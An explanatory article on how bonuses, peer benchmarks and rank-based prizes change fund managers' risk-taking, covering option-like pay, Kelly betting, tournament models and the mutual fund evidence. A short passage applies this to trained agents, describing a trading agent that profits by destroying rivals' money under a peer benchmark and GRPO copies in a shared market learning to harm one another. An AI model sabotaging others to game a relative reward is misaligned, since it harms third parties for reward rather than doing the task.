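Fund managers' pay is seldom linear. Ma, Tang and Gómez (2019), in *Portfolio Manager Compensation in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*, collected the pay contracts of managers at more than 4,500 American funds. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan, in *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, cite a 2016 version of that research, in which more than 98% of managers had some variable pay and more than 79% had variable pay that depended on performance against a specified benchmark. These contracts typically reward a manager for beating the benchmark but don't penalize one who falls short. If P is the portfolio's return and B the benchmark's, the bonus is proportional to

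max(0, P − B)

Such a bonus is an option, since the manager collects the difference if it is positive and owes nothing if it is negative. Suppose a fund is equally likely to beat its benchmark by 2 points or trail it by 2 points. The bonus is based on 2 points half the time and on nothing otherwise, which averages to 1 point. If the manager takes more risk and the difference becomes plus or minus 6, that average rises to 3 points, although the fund still only matches the index on average.

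If the difference follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which is the fund's tracking error, the average works out as

E[max(0, P − B)] = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4 σ

Suppose a fund manager's bonus is a share of any return above the index, with no penalty for falling short. If the fund matches its index on average and the yearly gap is normally distributed, the expected return that counts towards the bonus is 0.8% of the fund at a tracking error of 2% and 2.4% at 6%. The manager can triple the expected bonus by tripling the bets, which requires no skill. The manager would even accept a worse portfolio to take larger bets, because a fund with a tracking error of 6% that trails its index by nearly 4.5 points a year on average brings in the same expected bonus as a fund with a tracking error of 2% that keeps pace. If the manager were penalised equally for falling short,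 the expected bonus for a fund that keeps pace would be zero at any tracking error, and a risk-neutral manager would have no reason to gamble.

American law requires this symmetry in the performance fees that a fund's advisory company charges investors, so the fee must fall for bad results as it rises for good ones. No rule governs what the company pays its manager. Some economists defend the one-sided bonus because linear contracts draw too little effort from managers.

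How much a manager gains from extra risk depends on how close the fund is to its benchmark. Suppose the fund's tracking error for the rest of the year, the standard deviation of its return relative to the index, is 4 points. If the fund is level with the index, another point of tracking error adds 0.4 points to the expected bonus. If it is 8 points ahead or behind, the extra point adds only about 0.05, because the bonus is already nearly certain or nearly out of reach. Lee and colleagues predicted from this that managers close to their benchmark at midyear would raise their risk most, and found that pattern among American funds.

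When the benchmark is the average of other funds, a manager widens the gap by investing differently from them. In *Strategic Asset Allocation under Peer Group Benchmarks*, Roche and Sahuguet model managers who earn a fee only if they beat their peers. They find that a more competitive benchmark leads to more risk-taking and differentiation.

### Why a cautious manager hugs the index

Even with a linear reward, subtracting a benchmark changes the behaviour of a risk-averse agent. Such an agent wants to reduce the variation in r − b, and it can eliminate that variation by buying the index. Cash is safe for an agent rewarded for profit but risky for one judged against an index, because if the index swings by 20% a year, the gap between the index and cash does too.

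A standard way to model caution is to subtract a penalty for variance, so that the agent maximizes its expected reward minus (λ/2) times the variance of the reward, where a larger λ means more caution. Let the index beat cash by m on average, with variance v, and let the agent put a fraction w of its money in the index and the rest in cash. With an absolute-profit reward, the best choice is

w = m / (λv)

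With a benchmark-relative reward, only the difference w − 1 affects the result, so the best choice is

w = 1 + m / (λv)

Subtracting the benchmark raises an agent's index holding by an amount equal to 100% of its money. For m = 6%, a standard deviation of 20% (so v = 0.04) and λ = 3, an agent that wants profit puts 50% of its money in the index. An agent judged against the index puts in 150%, borrowing the extra half. If λ rises to 30, the first agent puts in 5% and the second 105%. With extreme caution, the first therefore holds almost all cash, while the second holds little more than the index.

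Suppose the manager's research suggests that the market will trail cash by 3% this year. With λ = 3, a manager with an absolute-profit reward would sell everything, or even bet against the market. A manager judged against the index would have a reason to ignore most of the research that investors paid for, and would keep 75% of the fund in the index. That manager would sell the whole holding only if the expected shortfall reached 12%.

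In 1992, Richard Roll showed that managers who minimize tracking error generally hold portfolios with more total risk than they need for their target return. In 1997, Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer estimated that the distortions from benchmarks could waste between 20% and 50% of the value of an active manager's information, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. They also did not find that benchmarks made managers work harder or helped investors to screen out bad ones. The lack of an effect on effort makes sense in the simple model above, because if a fund company doubles a manager's share of the outperformance, the manager can halve every bet against the index and face the same pay as before. Admati and Pfleiderer do not claim that benchmarks are a mistake in every case.

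Chicago Booth's *Benchmarking fund managers' pay can lower returns and raise fees* reports research by Anil Kashyap and colleagues, who find that benchmark incentives become less effective when everybody uses them. This may be because managers who all treat the same shares as safe bid up their price.

Most reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so a trading program would have no motive to hug an index unless its designer also penalized variance.

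### When the benchmark is made of rivals

The trader in the first example gained by destroying a rival's money once its benchmark was the average of its rivals. How much such an attack pays depends on the number of peers. With n of them, the reward is

R = r − (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n

With equal amounts invested, each dollar that one of n peers loses is worth 1/n dollars to the agent. The agent would pay up to a dollar to destroy a dollar if it had one peer, and up to 2 cents if it had fifty. A large group therefore gives some protection against targeted sabotage, but none against acts that hit all the peers at once, such as dumping a share they all own. If each peer loses a dollar, the agent gains a full dollar in relative terms, however many peers there are.

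The same thing would happen in GRPO if a designer ran the eight copies of the shop in one shared market instead of eight separate ones. Each copy's prices would affect the others' profits, so the group mean would depend on the copy's own action and the extra term in the update would no longer vanish. On average, each copy's update would increase its own profit minus the average profit of the others. This is a relative-profit reward, even though the code that computes the advantages would be the same.

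Evans, Gómez and colleagues (2021) found in *Peer versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers* that 71% of mutual fund managers have pay that depends at least partly on a peer benchmark, as opposed to a "pure" one such as the S&P 500. A typical peer benchmark is one of the Lipper indices, which Lee and colleagues describe as based on the thirty largest funds with the same objective. Harming a smaller fund would not improve a manager's score against such an index.

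Evans and colleagues also found that funds whose managers had peer benchmarks had a higher active share, meaning that their holdings differed more from the index. The published version of the paper (2023) reports higher effort and higher returns before fees. A plausible reason is that a manager can buy the S&P 500 but can't buy the current average of competing funds, whose holdings become public only later, so no portfolio is certain to match the benchmark. But fund companies choose their benchmarks, and those that use peers cater to more sophisticated investors who respond more to performance, which may account for part of the difference. The higher returns also come with higher fees. These findings compare one kind of benchmark with another, so they don't contradict Admati and Pfleiderer, who asked whether benchmarks were worth using at all.

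### Relative wealth and the Kelly rule

Wealth compounds, so a comparison of fortunes over many years is naturally a ratio. The standard rule for growing wealth is the Kelly criterion, which *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) defines as the allocation that maximizes the expected logarithm of final wealth. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bet on heads pays even money. An agent that stakes a fraction f of its wealth each time grows at an average rate of

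0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

which peaks at f = 20%, with growth of about 2% per bet. An agent that maximizes its expected dollars would instead stake everything each time. After ten bets it would have about six times its money on average, but it would be broke with a probability of 99.4%.

Now let the reward be the logarithm of the agent's wealth W relative to a rival's wealth V. Since

ln(W / V) = ln W − ln V

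this is a subtraction again. As long as the agent can't affect V, it should still stake 20%, so for an agent that already maximizes long-run growth, this comparison with a rival adds nothing. The Kelly rule also does well in direct competition. If the rival stakes 20% on the same toss and the agent stakes f, the expected ratio of their wealth, starting level, is

0.6 × (1 + f) / 1.2 + 0.4 × (1 − f) / 0.8 = 1

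for every f. No stake gets ahead of the Kelly bettor on average, not even staking everything. Robert Bell and Thomas Cover proved in 1980 that no investment strategy can push this expected ratio above 1 against a rival who follows the Kelly rule.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) describes the market selection hypothesis, one form of which holds that investors who maximize the growth of their wealth come to dominate asset markets. But the Kelly rule, which maximizes long-run growth, isn't right for everybody, even in the long run, because some investors will accept slower growth in return for smaller losses along the way.

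The answer changes again if the reward is the agent's expected share of total wealth after one bet. Andrew Lo, Allen Orr and Ruixun Zhang showed in 2018 that an investor who maximizes relative wealth should follow the Kelly rule only under certain conditions, and that the investor's initial relative wealth is critical. The table gives the stake that maximizes the agent's expected share after one toss of the coin if the rival keeps all its money in cash.

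| Agent's share before the toss | Best stake, as a fraction of its wealth |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 11% |

An agent with the same wealth as its rival bets almost exactly what the Kelly rule prescribes. A dominant agent bets about half as much, because further gains hardly raise its share while losses lower it more. An agent with a tenth of the wealth should stake everything, which raises its expected share to 10.9%, compared with 10.3% if it bets the Kelly stake. Staking everything also gives it a 40% chance of ending the round with nothing.

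## Why rank-based rewards change the appetite for risk

The agent with a tenth of the wealth bet everything because its share had more room to rise than to fall. A rank-based reward can make an agent even more willing to take risks. In a two-agent contest, the loser gets the same reward however far behind it finishes, so an agent that expects to lose gives up nothing if a gamble leaves it further behind.

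### One period left

Two traders compete for a prize that goes to the one with the higher return for the year. One has closed its books. The other has one period left to trade, expects to finish 5 points behind, and can choose how much risk to take. If its return is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, it must beat its own average by more than one standard deviation to win, which happens 16% of the time. A riskier strategy has a standard deviation of 15 points but lowers its expected return by 1 point. The trader then expects to finish 6 points behind, but that is only 0.4 of a standard deviation, so it wins 34% of the time.

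A trader that is 5 points ahead has the opposite incentive. It wins 84% of the time at the lower risk and 63% at the higher, even if the extra risk doesn't lower its expected return.

If d is the agent's expected lead, negative when it is behind, and σ is its standard deviation, then

P(win) = Φ(d / σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Since Φ always rises, the agent should choose the strategy with the highest ratio d/σ. More risk at the same mean moves the ratio towards zero from either side, which helps an agent that is behind and hurts one that is ahead.

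The ratio also determines how much expected return each trader would give up to change its risk. The trader that is 5 points behind has a ratio of −1. If it raised its standard deviation from 5 to 15, it would have the same ratio when it expected to finish 15 points behind, so it would give up as much as 10 points of expected return to take the higher risk. The leader would give up as much as 3.3 points to cut its standard deviation from 15 to 5. A risk-neutral agent rewarded for absolute profit would give up nothing for either change. A personal dislike of risk would not change the contestants' choices, because a contest with one prize has only two outcomes and the best strategy is whichever wins more often. A program trained on a win-or-lose reward in games against copies of itself has the same incentive.

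### How many places pay

With more contestants, the number of prizes determines whether risk helps. In the table, ten equally good agents have independent, normally distributed results, and the standard deviation of one agent's results is doubled.

| Places that pay, out of ten | Chance of a prize at the same risk as the others | Chance at twice the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 23.9% |
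| 3 | 30% | 39.0% |
| 5 | 50% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 70% | 61.0% |
| 9 | 90% | 76.1% |

*Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* gives the general rule that contestants should prefer more risk if fewer than half of them win, and less if more than half do. When exactly the top half wins, an average result is right on the border, and the extra good years that come from taking more risk exactly offset the extra bad ones. When only last place goes unpaid, an average result is already safe, so more risk can only increase the chance of going unpaid.

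With a single prize, an agent can gain from taking more risk even if this greatly lowers its expected return. Suppose the returns of the other nine agents have a standard deviation of 5 points. An agent that doubles its own standard deviation and gives up 5 points of expected return still wins 11.7% of the time, up from 10%. If all ten do the same, each again wins 10% of the time, but with an expected return 5 points lower. An agent that then returned to the safer strategy alone would win only 9.9% of the time, so none has an incentive to switch back.

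A penalty for coming last can remove the incentive to take extra risk. In the ten-agent example, doubling the standard deviation also raises the chance of last place from 10% to 23.9%, so a fine for the bottom agent equal to the winner's prize exactly cancels the gain. Gilpatric (2009), in *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks*, similarly argues that when contestants choose both their effort and their risk, an organizer can combine a prize for first place with a penalty for last to encourage effort without also encouraging risk-taking. *Grind or Gamble?* explains that this scheme assumes at least three contestants and that taking on extra risk is costly.

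### When rivals can respond

The discussion so far has treated rivals' behavior as fixed. In the simplest game where rivals can respond, two contestants see the standings and each chooses how much to stake on bets of its own, up to some limit. The laggard takes as much risk as it can, and the leader takes none. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024) show in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* that adding a third contestant changes the leader's choice.

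Suppose each contestant can take risk up to a standard deviation of 10 points, and the rivals take the maximum. A leader 2 points ahead of a single rival wins 57.9% of the time if it plays safe and 55.6% if it also takes the maximum risk. If there is a second rival level with the first, the safe leader wins only 33.6% of the time, because both rivals must fall short, while a leader taking the maximum risk wins 39.1%. With a lead of 10 points over both rivals, playing safe is better again, at 70.8% against 63.4%. The switch comes at a lead of a little over 5 points, and Chen and colleagues find that the necessary lead grows with the number of rivals. Everyone in their model starts at maximum risk, because only the leader gets the valuable option to play safe later. Laggards stay at maximum risk, and the leader reduces its risk once it is far enough ahead.

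Other models in which contestants can see the standings give similar results. In *Ranking games and gambling*, Anderson (2011) lets two contestants decide in every round whether to make an even-money bet. If the odds are against them, only the one who is behind bets. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), only the contestant who is behind makes a risky move with a low return, but both make it if the return is high enough.

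Taylor (2003), in *Risk-taking behavior in mutual fund tournaments*, reaches the opposite conclusion about leaders. In his model, two fund managers choose between a riskless asset and a risky one. The leader can protect the lead by holding the same asset as the laggard, but the laggard wants to hold a different one, so both must make their choices hard to predict.

The following example has the same structure. One manager is 5 points ahead, and for the rest of the year both must choose between cash and a single stock fund, which beats cash by 5 points on average with a standard deviation of 15. If they choose the same thing, the leader wins. If the leader sits in cash and the laggard buys stocks, the laggard wins half the time. If the leader buys stocks and the laggard sits in cash, the laggard needs stocks to trail cash by more than 5 points, which happens 25% of the time. In equilibrium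 each must choose with probabilities that leave the other indifferent:

| | Chooses stocks | Chooses cash |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 66% | 34% |
| Laggard | 34% | 66% |

The leader chooses stocks about twice as often as the laggard, because stocks usually go up and a leader who holds cash is easier to catch. The laggard wins 17% of the time overall. If stocks and cash had the same expected return, both managers would choose each with equal probability.

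Taylor's result depends on the leader and the laggard having access to the same risk. Chen and colleagues point out that a laggard with a wider choice of investments has no reason to buy the market, because the leader can buy it too. It will look for bets that nobody else is making, since the leader can't easily copy a position it can't see.

### Many managers and an average

Basak and Makarov (2010), in *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints*, also find that managers who are ahead take more risk, but for a different reason. Their model has too many managers for any one of them to affect the industry average. Each fund attracts new money according to the gap between its performance and that average, and the inflow rises more and more steeply with the gap. Strictly, this rewards relative performance rather than rank. Like the one-sided bonus, it pays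 more on average when the gap varies more, so a risk-neutral manager wants to be as far from the average as possible in either direction.

Each manager can hold a stock or a riskless bond but cannot borrow or sell short (sell borrowed shares to bet on a fall). Suppose the average fund has $100 and half of the industry's money is in the stock. A 1% rise in the stock adds 50 cents to the average fund. A manager with $110 in the stock gains $1.10, which is 60 cents more than the average fund. In the bond, the same manager would gain 50 cents less than the average fund, so the stock gives the larger gap. A manager with $90 in the stock would gain 90 cents, only 40 cents more than the average fund, so the bond's 50-cent gap is larger. Managers who are ahead at midyear therefore hold the stock, and those who are behind hold the bond.

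The managers can't all hold the stock, because the average would then move with it and a manager could stand out only by holding the bond. If midyear fortunes are evenly spread between $90 and $110, the top 48% of managers hold the stock.

A manager with $101 moves 51 cents from the average in the stock and 50 cents in the bond, so a one-cent difference determines where all the money goes. Risk aversion can easily outweigh a difference that small. Basak and Makarov use a standard scale of risk aversion and treat an average of 3 as realistic. When inflows rise smoothly with performance, the pattern appears only for managers below about 1.2, and more cautious managers choose nearly the same portfolio whether they are ahead or behind. When inflows stay flat until a fund beats the average by 10 points and then climb, the pattern holds up to a risk aversion of 5. The prediction for a typical manager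 therefore depends on whether the reward has this kind of kink.

The ban on short sales matters less than the paper's title suggests. Without it, managers who care mostly about inflows still take more risk when they are ahead, though cautious managers can take the same risk or less. In a companion model by Basak and Makarov, two managers do influence each other. They gamble in opposite directions when their performance is close. The model can have several equilibria, and each manager's best policy depends on the other's risk tolerance.

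### When to stop gambling

Contestants often can't see the standings. In some online casino tournaments, players pay a fixed entry fee for chips to gamble with, and whoever has the most chips at the end takes the prize. Seel and Strack (2013), in *Gambling in contests*, model such a contest. Each contestant watches its own fortune rise and fall at random and chooses when to stop, but must stop if it goes bankrupt. The contestant with the highest final fortune wins.

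Everyone stopping at once can't be an equilibrium, even when the game is unfavourable. If everyone else stops with $100, a contestant in a fair game can play until it has either $101 or nothing. It reaches $101 and wins about 99% of the time. The others would then do better by aiming slightly higher. In the equilibrium of a fair game with two contestants, each ends with an amount that is equally likely to be anything between nothing and $200, as Feng and Hobson (2016) describe in *Gambling in contests with random initial law*.

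A mildly unfavourable game does more damage than a terrible one. Let two contestants start with $100 each, in a game whose daily result has a standard deviation of $10. The formula in the working-paper version by Seel and Strack gives these average losses:

| Expected loss per day of play | Average loss by the end, per contestant |
|---|---|
| 10 cents | $2.80 |
| 92 cents | $8.60 |
| $10 | $1.50 |

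Contestants lose more per day in a worse game, but they also stop sooner, so the loss is biggest, at about 92 cents, in moderately unfavourable games. The losses arise only if contestants can watch their results and change their minds about when to stop. If they had to fix a stopping date in advance, they would stop immediately in any unfavourable game. Seel and Strack remark that paying contestants in proportion to their absolute performance would prevent the losses altogether.

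The contestant that starts behind takes more risk here too. With $60 against its rival's $100 in a fair game, it first plays until it has $100 or nothing, and it loses everything 40% of the time. If it survives, it plays exactly as its rival does. Overall, it wins the contest 30% of the time.

Anderson's contestants will take bets that lose on average. When two of them play a long game without seeing each other's results, they refuse to start betting only if each even-money bet wins less than about a third of the time.

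The number of prizes affects more than the amount of risk. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) models contestants who can choose any spread of results, as long as the average stays fixed and nobody ends below zero. For ten contestants with an average of $100 each, the equilibrium is as follows.

| Who gets the prize | Highest possible result | Median result | Chance of ending below $50 |
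|---|---|---|---|
| First place only | $1,000 | $2 | 72% |
| The top five, equally | $200 | $100 | 39% |
| Everyone but the last, equally | $111 | $111 | 6% |

With a single prize, contestants in effect buy lottery tickets, and half of them end with less than $2. When they only need to avoid coming last, they accept a small chance of disaster in return for a modest gain most of the time. This risk would be easy to miss, since the results look steady until something goes wrong.

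The middle row also shows a limit to the earlier rule that an agent gains nothing from risk when half the field wins. That rule applies to an agent that can only widen or narrow a bell curve. An agent that can change the curve's shape does gain, because it can concentrate its results just above the cutoff for winning and far below it. In the equilibrium for five prizes, 39% of results are below $50 and another 39% are above $150.

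### Where the models agree

Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) identify two predictions as robust across a broad class of these contests: contestants take risks almost everywhere, and potential losses are largest at an intermediate level of disadvantage. They tested both in a laboratory version of the stopping game. According to Fang and colleagues, behaviour in that experiment departed from the theory partly because subjects enjoyed playing, so it is hard to attribute all of the gambling to the reward.

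The evidence for the effect of the prizes is better. Fang and colleagues had their own subjects build a spread of results directly with a graphical tool instead of playing a game of chance. As predicted, subjects chose wider spreads with a longer upper tail when prizes were steeper or when contestants were added without adding prizes. Contrary to the theory, enlarging a contest while keeping the proportion of winners constant did not widen the spread. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021) reports the same link between unequal rewards and wider spreads in earlier theoretical work. However, the link depends on what counts as unequal. Fang and colleagues show that a transfer from the first prize to the last can encourage risk, even though it makes the prizes more equal, because it softens the punishment for coming last.

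Models differ in how skewed their results are, mostly because their assumptions about ruin differ. With two contestants and one prize, Anderson still finds a long lower tail, while Fang and colleagues find an even spread. Anderson's contestants can lose without limit, and some lose a great deal because a contestant with no hope of winning has no reason to stop. A bankruptcy rule cuts off that tail. An agent trading with borrowed money, or in a simulation that lets its balance go negative, is closer to Anderson's case.

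The least settled prediction is whether a leader will play safe. It should if it has a comfortable lead over rivals whose bets it can't copy. It may gamble if it has a thin lead over many rivals, if the laggards can only make bets that it can copy, or if its reward keeps growing as its lead widens. Chen and colleagues note that some studies of real funds find laggards taking more risk than leaders in some years and less in others. Rank-based rewards can produce either pattern, so the reversal doesn't show that managers ignore their rank.

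## What fund managers do when they are ranked

Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory on ranking and risk comes from mutual funds, which pool the savings of many investors. Newspapers and rating firms rank thousands of these funds every year, and the funds publish their returns, so researchers can check whether managers who are behind in June take more risk in the rest of the year. Over thirty years, researchers have reached conflicting answers, largely because they measure risk in different ways.

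### Why funds resemble a tournament

A fund company charges investors a percentage of the money it manages, so it earns more when its funds grow. *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, a 1990s article in strategy+business by the University of Texas economists Keith Brown and Laura Starks, puts the usual fee at 0.25% to 0.60%. New money goes mostly to the funds with the best past results, while funds with poor results stay about the same size. A graph of new money against performance is steep for the best performers and flat for the worst, a shape economists call convex.

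Chen and colleagues found a convex relationship again in American data from 1999 to 2022. The top 5% of funds in each category grew by nearly 12% from new money over the following year, and inflows rose most sharply with rank within the top fifth. A $1 billion fund that charges 0.5% earns another $600,000 a year in fees if it grows by 12%.

Like the one-sided bonus, a convex relationship between a fund's performance and the new money it attracts gives a manager a reason to gamble. Suppose a middling fund attracts no new money, and its manager can make a bet that is equally likely to move it to the top or the bottom of the rankings. If finishing at the top adds 12% to the fund's size and finishing at the bottom leaves it unchanged, the bet adds 6% on average. If finishing at the bottom shrinks the fund by 12%, the bet adds nothing on average. The case for calling funds a tournament therefore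 depends on the shape of the relationship, which is in dispute. According to Lee and colleagues, Spiegel and Zhang found in 2013 that it is a straight line when researchers estimate it properly.

Managers' own bonuses can create a similar incentive. Brown and Starks describe a typical scheme that pays a bonus of 100% of salary for finishing in the top quarter of comparable funds, 50% for the next quarter and nothing below the median. A manager who is sure to finish just below the median gets no bonus. If that manager takes enough risk to make all four quarters equally likely, the expected bonus rises to 37.5% of salary. For a manager who is sure to finish in the second quarter, the same gamble would reduce the expected bonus from 50% to 37.5%.

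### The 1996 study

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested whether managers respond to these incentives, using 334 growth-oriented American funds, the kind that the press and investors follow most closely. The paper's abstract dates the data from 1976 to 1991, but Brown and Starks write in strategy+business that they analysed 1980 to 1991. Later researchers who split the results into two halves also begin in 1980, so the tests probably don't include 1976 to 1979.

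The study treats each calendar year as a separate contest. It calls a fund a midyear loser if its return so far is below the median and a midyear winner if it is above. For each fund, the researchers then calculated a ratio:

volatility ratio = volatility after midyear / volatility before midyear

Volatility here is the standard deviation of the fund's monthly returns. If a fund's volatility rises from 4% a month to 5%, its ratio is 1.25. Such a rise may only mean that the whole market became more volatile, so the researchers compared each fund's ratio with that year's median. This puts every fund in one of four cells: losers with high ratios, losers with low ratios, winners with high ratios, and winners with low ratios. If performance had no bearing on risk, each cell would hold 25% of the funds. Melton, Zorn and DeFusco explain in *Mutual Fund Tournaments* that the original study also tried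 ending the first part of the year in different months, from April to August.

Brown and colleagues found more losers with high ratios, and more winners with low ones, than chance would predict. The pattern was much stronger in the later years, when the press was paying more attention to rankings. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, report that Brown and colleagues found no difference between winners and losers from 1980 to 1985, so the result comes from 1986 to 1991.

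The four cells show how often losers raised their risk by more than the median fund, but not by how much. The frequencies can also be misleading in a large sample. If 27% of funds were losers with high ratios, then 54% of losers would have high ratios, compared with 46% of winners. With 2,000 independent observations, that difference would easily be statistically significant, but an investor could learn little from it about any particular fund. The observations are also not fully independent, since funds of the same type own many of the same shares.

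### Monthly and daily returns

Half a year contains only six monthly returns. If returns are independent and normally distributed, a volatility estimate based on those six has a typical error of about 30%. Using the roughly 126 daily returns from the same period reduces the error to about 6%.

Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test with daily returns. His funds showed the 1996 pattern in monthly data but not in daily data. According to Melton and colleagues, his sample was 230 domestic share funds from 1985 to 1995, so it included the years when the original effect was strongest.

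Busse traces the false pattern to autocorrelation, the tendency of one day's return to resemble the next day's. Noise alone would make a real pattern harder to see but wouldn't create a false one. If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.1, monthly returns are about 9% more volatile than they would be with the same daily volatility and no correlation. If this correlation changes differently for winners and losers at midyear, their monthly ratios move apart even if no manager has altered the fund's daily risk.

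The pattern doesn't always appear with the monthly method, either. Melton and colleagues applied it to global and international share funds from 1989 to 1997 and called the evidence for tournament behaviour "weak at best". In some of their tests on international growth funds, midyear losers took less risk than winners. They suggest that people buy such funds mainly to diversify across countries and pay less attention to rank. If so, these managers have less to gain from a high rank, and the absence of an effect fits the theory. But the effect would also be absent if the original finding was an artefact.

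### Risk that drifts back to normal

Winners and losers may also differ in risk before either group has reacted to anything. Suppose the market has a volatility of 15%, and a riskier fund moves 1.2 times as much as the market while a safer one moves 0.8 times as much, so their volatilities are 18% and 12%. Over the following months, ordinary trading moves both funds towards the average, to 1.1 and 0.9 times the market. The volatility ratio, later volatility divided by earlier volatility, is then 0.92 for the riskier fund and 1.13 for the safer one.

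If the market rose 10% in the first half of the year, the cautious fund trails, with a return of 8% against the bold fund's 12%, and it appears to have raised its risk to catch up. If the market fell 10%, the bold fund trails and appears to have lowered its risk. In both cases, the change in risk occurs without either manager looking at a ranking. In 2012, Christopher Schwarz argued that this drift in risk, called mean reversion, could produce a tournament effect mechanically.

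In *Mutual Fund Risk*, Cullen, Gasbarro and colleagues (2009) studied funds' trades to try to separate deliberate changes in risk from drift. They used the shareholdings of 3,142 American funds from 1991 to 2006. For each fund and each period, usually a quarter, they calculated how much every share contributed to the portfolio's risk and sorted the shares by that contribution into 20 groups of equal value. A manager who buys mostly from the riskiest groups and sells mostly from the safest is probably trying to raise the fund's risk. Trades spread evenly over the groups suggest some other purpose, such as acting on a view about a particular company.

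The researchers found mean reversion in the funds as a whole, but none among those that had clearly traded to change their risk. Past returns didn't explain whether those funds had raised or lowered their risk. There was weak evidence that managers who had performed poorly deliberately reduced their funds' volatility.

These results are hard to reconcile with a general habit of gambling when behind, but the test may have missed some gambling. Cullen and colleagues looked at returns over the previous three, six or nine months throughout the year, while the tournament argument is about the last months before a December ranking. They also counted a trade as deliberate only if the pattern was statistically detectable in a single fund's trading over one period, so the test would not have detected a manager who made only a few modest bets.

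### Distance from the market

A ranked manager cares about the gap between the fund and its competitors, and total volatility is a poor measure of that gap. Suppose a fund copies the market index and has a volatility of 15%. If its manager moves a third of the money into cash, volatility falls to 10%, but tracking error rises from zero to 5%. Judged by tracking error, the manager has made a large bet that the market will fall, even though the drop in volatility suggests caution.

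Hsiu-lang Chen and George Pennacchi built a model in which tracking error is the right measure. In a paper published in 2009, they found that managers who were doing poorly raised their tracking error but not necessarily their total volatility. This supports a modified version of Brown and colleagues' finding, in which managers who are behind move away from the index but don't always make the fund riskier for its investors. The modified version fits the theory better, because a bet that every competitor shares can't change anyone's rank.

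But the evidence on tracking error also conflicts. Cullen and colleagues found that many more funds traded to reduce tracking error than to increase it, especially funds that already had little. They found no connection between deliberate changes in tracking error and earlier performance. A manager who stays close to the index after a bad start may be afraid of falling further behind.

### When managers fear for their jobs

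Fund companies are more likely to dismiss managers with poor results, and a dismissed manager loses income, reputation and often the chance of another job in the industry. Like a penalty for coming last in a contest, the threat of dismissal discourages risk. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele reasoned that whether the hope of a bonus outweighs the fear of dismissal should depend on the market. After the market falls, investors put little new money into funds, so even the best funds attract few new customers and bonuses shrink. Companies also close more funds and open fewer. After the market rises, the best funds can attract more money, and a manager who loses a job can more easily find another.

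They calculated each fund's "intended risk" for the second half of the year from its actual holdings in those months and the volatility each share had shown in the first half. If a manager keeps the same portfolio while its shares become more volatile, intended risk doesn't change, although the fund's observed volatility rises.

The data contain 18,924 yearly observations of American funds from 1980 to 2003. In years when the market was up at midyear, losers raised their intended risk more than winners. In the seven years when it was down, winners raised theirs more, and the best-placed managers' increase exceeded the worst-placed managers' by about a tenth of the average fund's risk. The result was significant and in the predicted direction in 17 of the 24 years, and significant in the opposite direction in one. With all the years combined, rank and risk showed no relationship.

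The size of the market's return mattered as well as its direction. Kempf and colleagues compared each year's gap in risk-taking between the best-placed and worst-placed managers with the market's return in the first half of the year. For every 10 percentage points of additional return, the worst-placed managers' risk-taking rose relative to the best-placed managers' by roughly 6% of the average fund's risk. The market's return accounted for about half of the year-to-year variation in the gap.

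This could explain why earlier studies disagree. By their classification, two of the six years from 1980 to 1985 were down years, and Brown and colleagues found no effect in that period. They did find one in the next six years, none of which were down years. In separate work, Kempf and Ruenzi had also found that losers raised their risk more than winners before 1996 and less from 1997 onwards.

Mean reversion, however, would produce the same pattern. In the example of the two drifting funds, the loser raised its risk after a rising market and reduced it after a falling one, although bonuses and dismissal played no part. Intended risk excludes changes in the volatility of the shares themselves, but it includes changes in a fund's holdings, which ordinary trading can shift towards the average. Kempf and colleagues report that their result holds after controlling for the characteristics of the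 fund, its company and its category, and for surprises in first-half risk, which they found managers strongly offset. Fear of dismissal is a plausible explanation, but seven down years, three of them in a row from 2000 to 2002, are not enough evidence to establish which mechanism is at work.

### Leaders who protect their lead

Most of these studies compare losers with winners, so a change in either group could produce a gap between them. If leaders become more careful while losers do nothing, losers look bold by comparison. Chen and colleagues argue that this is what happens. Their model, described in the previous section, predicts that only the leader changes strategy, and only once its lead is large enough.

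They tested the prediction on 58,419 yearly observations of funds from 1999 to 2022, using daily returns. They sorted the funds into twelve categories by the shares they held, such as those of large growth companies or cheap shares in small companies, and treated each category in each year as a separate contest. In a normal year, funds in the middle of their category reduced their annual volatility by about 2 points in the second half of the year. Funds in the top fifth at midyear reduced theirs by 0.42 points more than the middle group. Funds in the bottom fifth also reduced theirs by 0.34 points more than the middle group, which the model doesn't predict. The average fund had a volatility of 20%, so these changes are small.

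Most of the leaders' reduction in volatility came from the very best funds. The table shows how much funds changed their volatility compared with the middle of their category, in percentage points. The columns show when the researchers ranked the funds and began measuring the change.

| Place in category | Start of July | Start of October | Start of December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th to 90th percentile | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
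| 90th to 95th percentile | +0.01 | −0.80 | −1.14 |
| Top 5% | −1.90 | −2.13 | −2.27 |

Among the leading funds, only the top 5% noticeably reduced risk in July. By December, funds just below them did too. Leaders should behave this way if a given lead becomes safer as the end of the contest approaches. The bottom fifth's risk reductions shrank over the same months until they were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

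Part of this could be risk returning to its normal level. Funds that make large bets are more likely to finish the first half near the top or the bottom than in the middle, so a return to normal would lower volatility at both ends of the ranking. Chen and colleagues reply that the size of a fund's lead affected its risk much more than the size of a fund's deficit did. A return to normal does not obviously explain that difference, or why leaders grew more cautious towards December.

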